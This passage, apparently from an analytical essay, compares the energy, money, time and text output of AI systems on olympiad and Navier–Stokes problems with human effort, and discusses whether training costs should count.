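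The largest energy gap comes from the live run at the 2026 informatics olympiad, in which NVIDIA's Ultra-CC beat the best student by 37 points, or 7%. Its 10,800 programs would have taken about 540 kilowatt-hours at Epoch AI's rate, but if all 760 chips had run for the full ten hours at about 1.4 kilowatts each, they would have used over 10,000 kilowatt-hours. A contestant's brain used 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so the system used between roughly 2,700 and 53,000 times as much energy.

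With the same energy budget as a human contestant, Ultra-CC could have generated only about four programs in the whole contest, less than one per problem. On the previous year's problems, it earned 304 points with one attempt at each, below the 438.3 needed for gold. The energy comparison therefore supports the amplification view of this result more clearly than comparisons on time, money or attempts do.

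The energy estimates are rough. Epoch AI's figure is for GPT-4o, and a larger model could use ten or more times as much energy per token. Counting only the brain understates human energy use, because the brain depends on the body, which needs about 100 watts in all. But a brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as when it is solving a problem, so the additional energy a student spends on an olympiad is close to nothing. The gaps on ARC and in the informatics olympiad are large enough to remain after most of these corrections, but the near-tie in mathematics would not.

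### Ten thousand agents in working years

The size of the Navier–Stokes run in years of human work depends almost entirely on the conversion used. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| What the conversion equalises | Calculation | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.7 million to $6.5 million at $100 an hour | 14 to 33 |
| Energy, whole body all year | 78 megawatt-hours at 876 kilowatt-hours a year | 89 |
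| Hours | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 440 |
| Energy, brain during working hours | 78 megawatt-hours at 40 kilowatt-hours a year | 1,950 |
| Amount of text | 130 billion tokens, spoken at 150 words a minute | 5,400 |

The figure of 440 years is an upper limit, because OpenAI did not say that all 10,000 agents worked from start to finish. More importantly, an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of an expert's, so the figure does not represent 440 years of expert work.

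Some of the differences make an agent's hour worth less. All the agents started with the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots, and many must have repeated each other's work. None had more than 88 hours to build on its own ideas. Forty-four mathematicians working together for ten years would put in the same 440 years of work, but they could develop new specialities, learn from one another's failures and return to an idea years later. Under METR's rule about tasks, the work of ten thousand separate agents counts as 88 hours of work done ten thousand times, except to the extent that they exchanged results.

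Clock time, however, can understate how much an agent does, because agents write faster than people talk. An agent that wrote 13 million tokens in 88 hours produced about 41 every second. A person talking without a break would need about 1,100 hours to say as much, which is more than half a working year. By that measure, each agent had the equivalent of far more than 88 hours to follow one line of thought, although much of the text may have been repetition or routine calculation.

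Comparing costs seems the most useful way to judge whether the run was extravagant. Mathematicians have almost certainly spent far more than 33 person-years on the Navier–Stokes problem since it became a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000. The proof was therefore cheap compared with their unsuccessful efforts, although OpenAI's agents could draw on everything those mathematicians had published.

### Whether training counts

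All these comparisons leave out the resources used to train the model. A critic can object that two cents understates the cost of an answer from a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The usual reply is that the comparisons also leave out what it took to produce the student, including eighteen years of upbringing and schooling before the olympiad and the evolution of the human brain.

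The reply holds up reasonably well for education. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240,000 megawatt-hours, as much as the brains of 76,000 students use while growing up. That is an enormous amount for one olympiad result, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every student has to learn mathematics from the beginning. Once the model does the work of more than 76,000 people, its training has used less energy per person than their brains did while growing up.

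The same applies to money. If training costs $1 billion and the model then writes a quadrillion tokens for its users, the training cost comes to $1 per million tokens. That would add 2% to the price of GPT-6 Astra's output. Training is a much larger share of the cost per token for an experimental model that a company runs on a few famous problems and never releases, unless the work on it also goes into later products.

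Evolution is harder to use as a reply, because it contributed to the model's abilities as well as the student's. Language models learn mostly from text written by people with evolved brains and years of schooling. A total that includes evolution for the student should also include it for the model, so it is simpler to leave evolution out of both.

Whether to count training and education depends on the question. Someone who wants the next answer needs to count only the cost of producing it, because the model's training and the mathematician's degree are already paid for. A comparison of how efficiently they learn has to include training, and people learn far more efficiently. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A student who reads 20,000 words a day for ten years reads about 100 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

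Supporters of the amplification view have particular reason to count training in these comparisons, because a model that succeeds on its first attempt may owe that success to a search its developer paid for during reinforcement learning. But a student who has practised on thousands of old olympiad problems benefits in much the same way, and people don't usually call that student's solution brute force. The important test for both is whether the practice carries over to new problems.

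Training on the very problem being solved clearly counts as part of the compute used to solve it. At its largest budget, AlphaProof used 500 TPU-days per problem on such training, and these count just as a student's three days of work on a single problem would.
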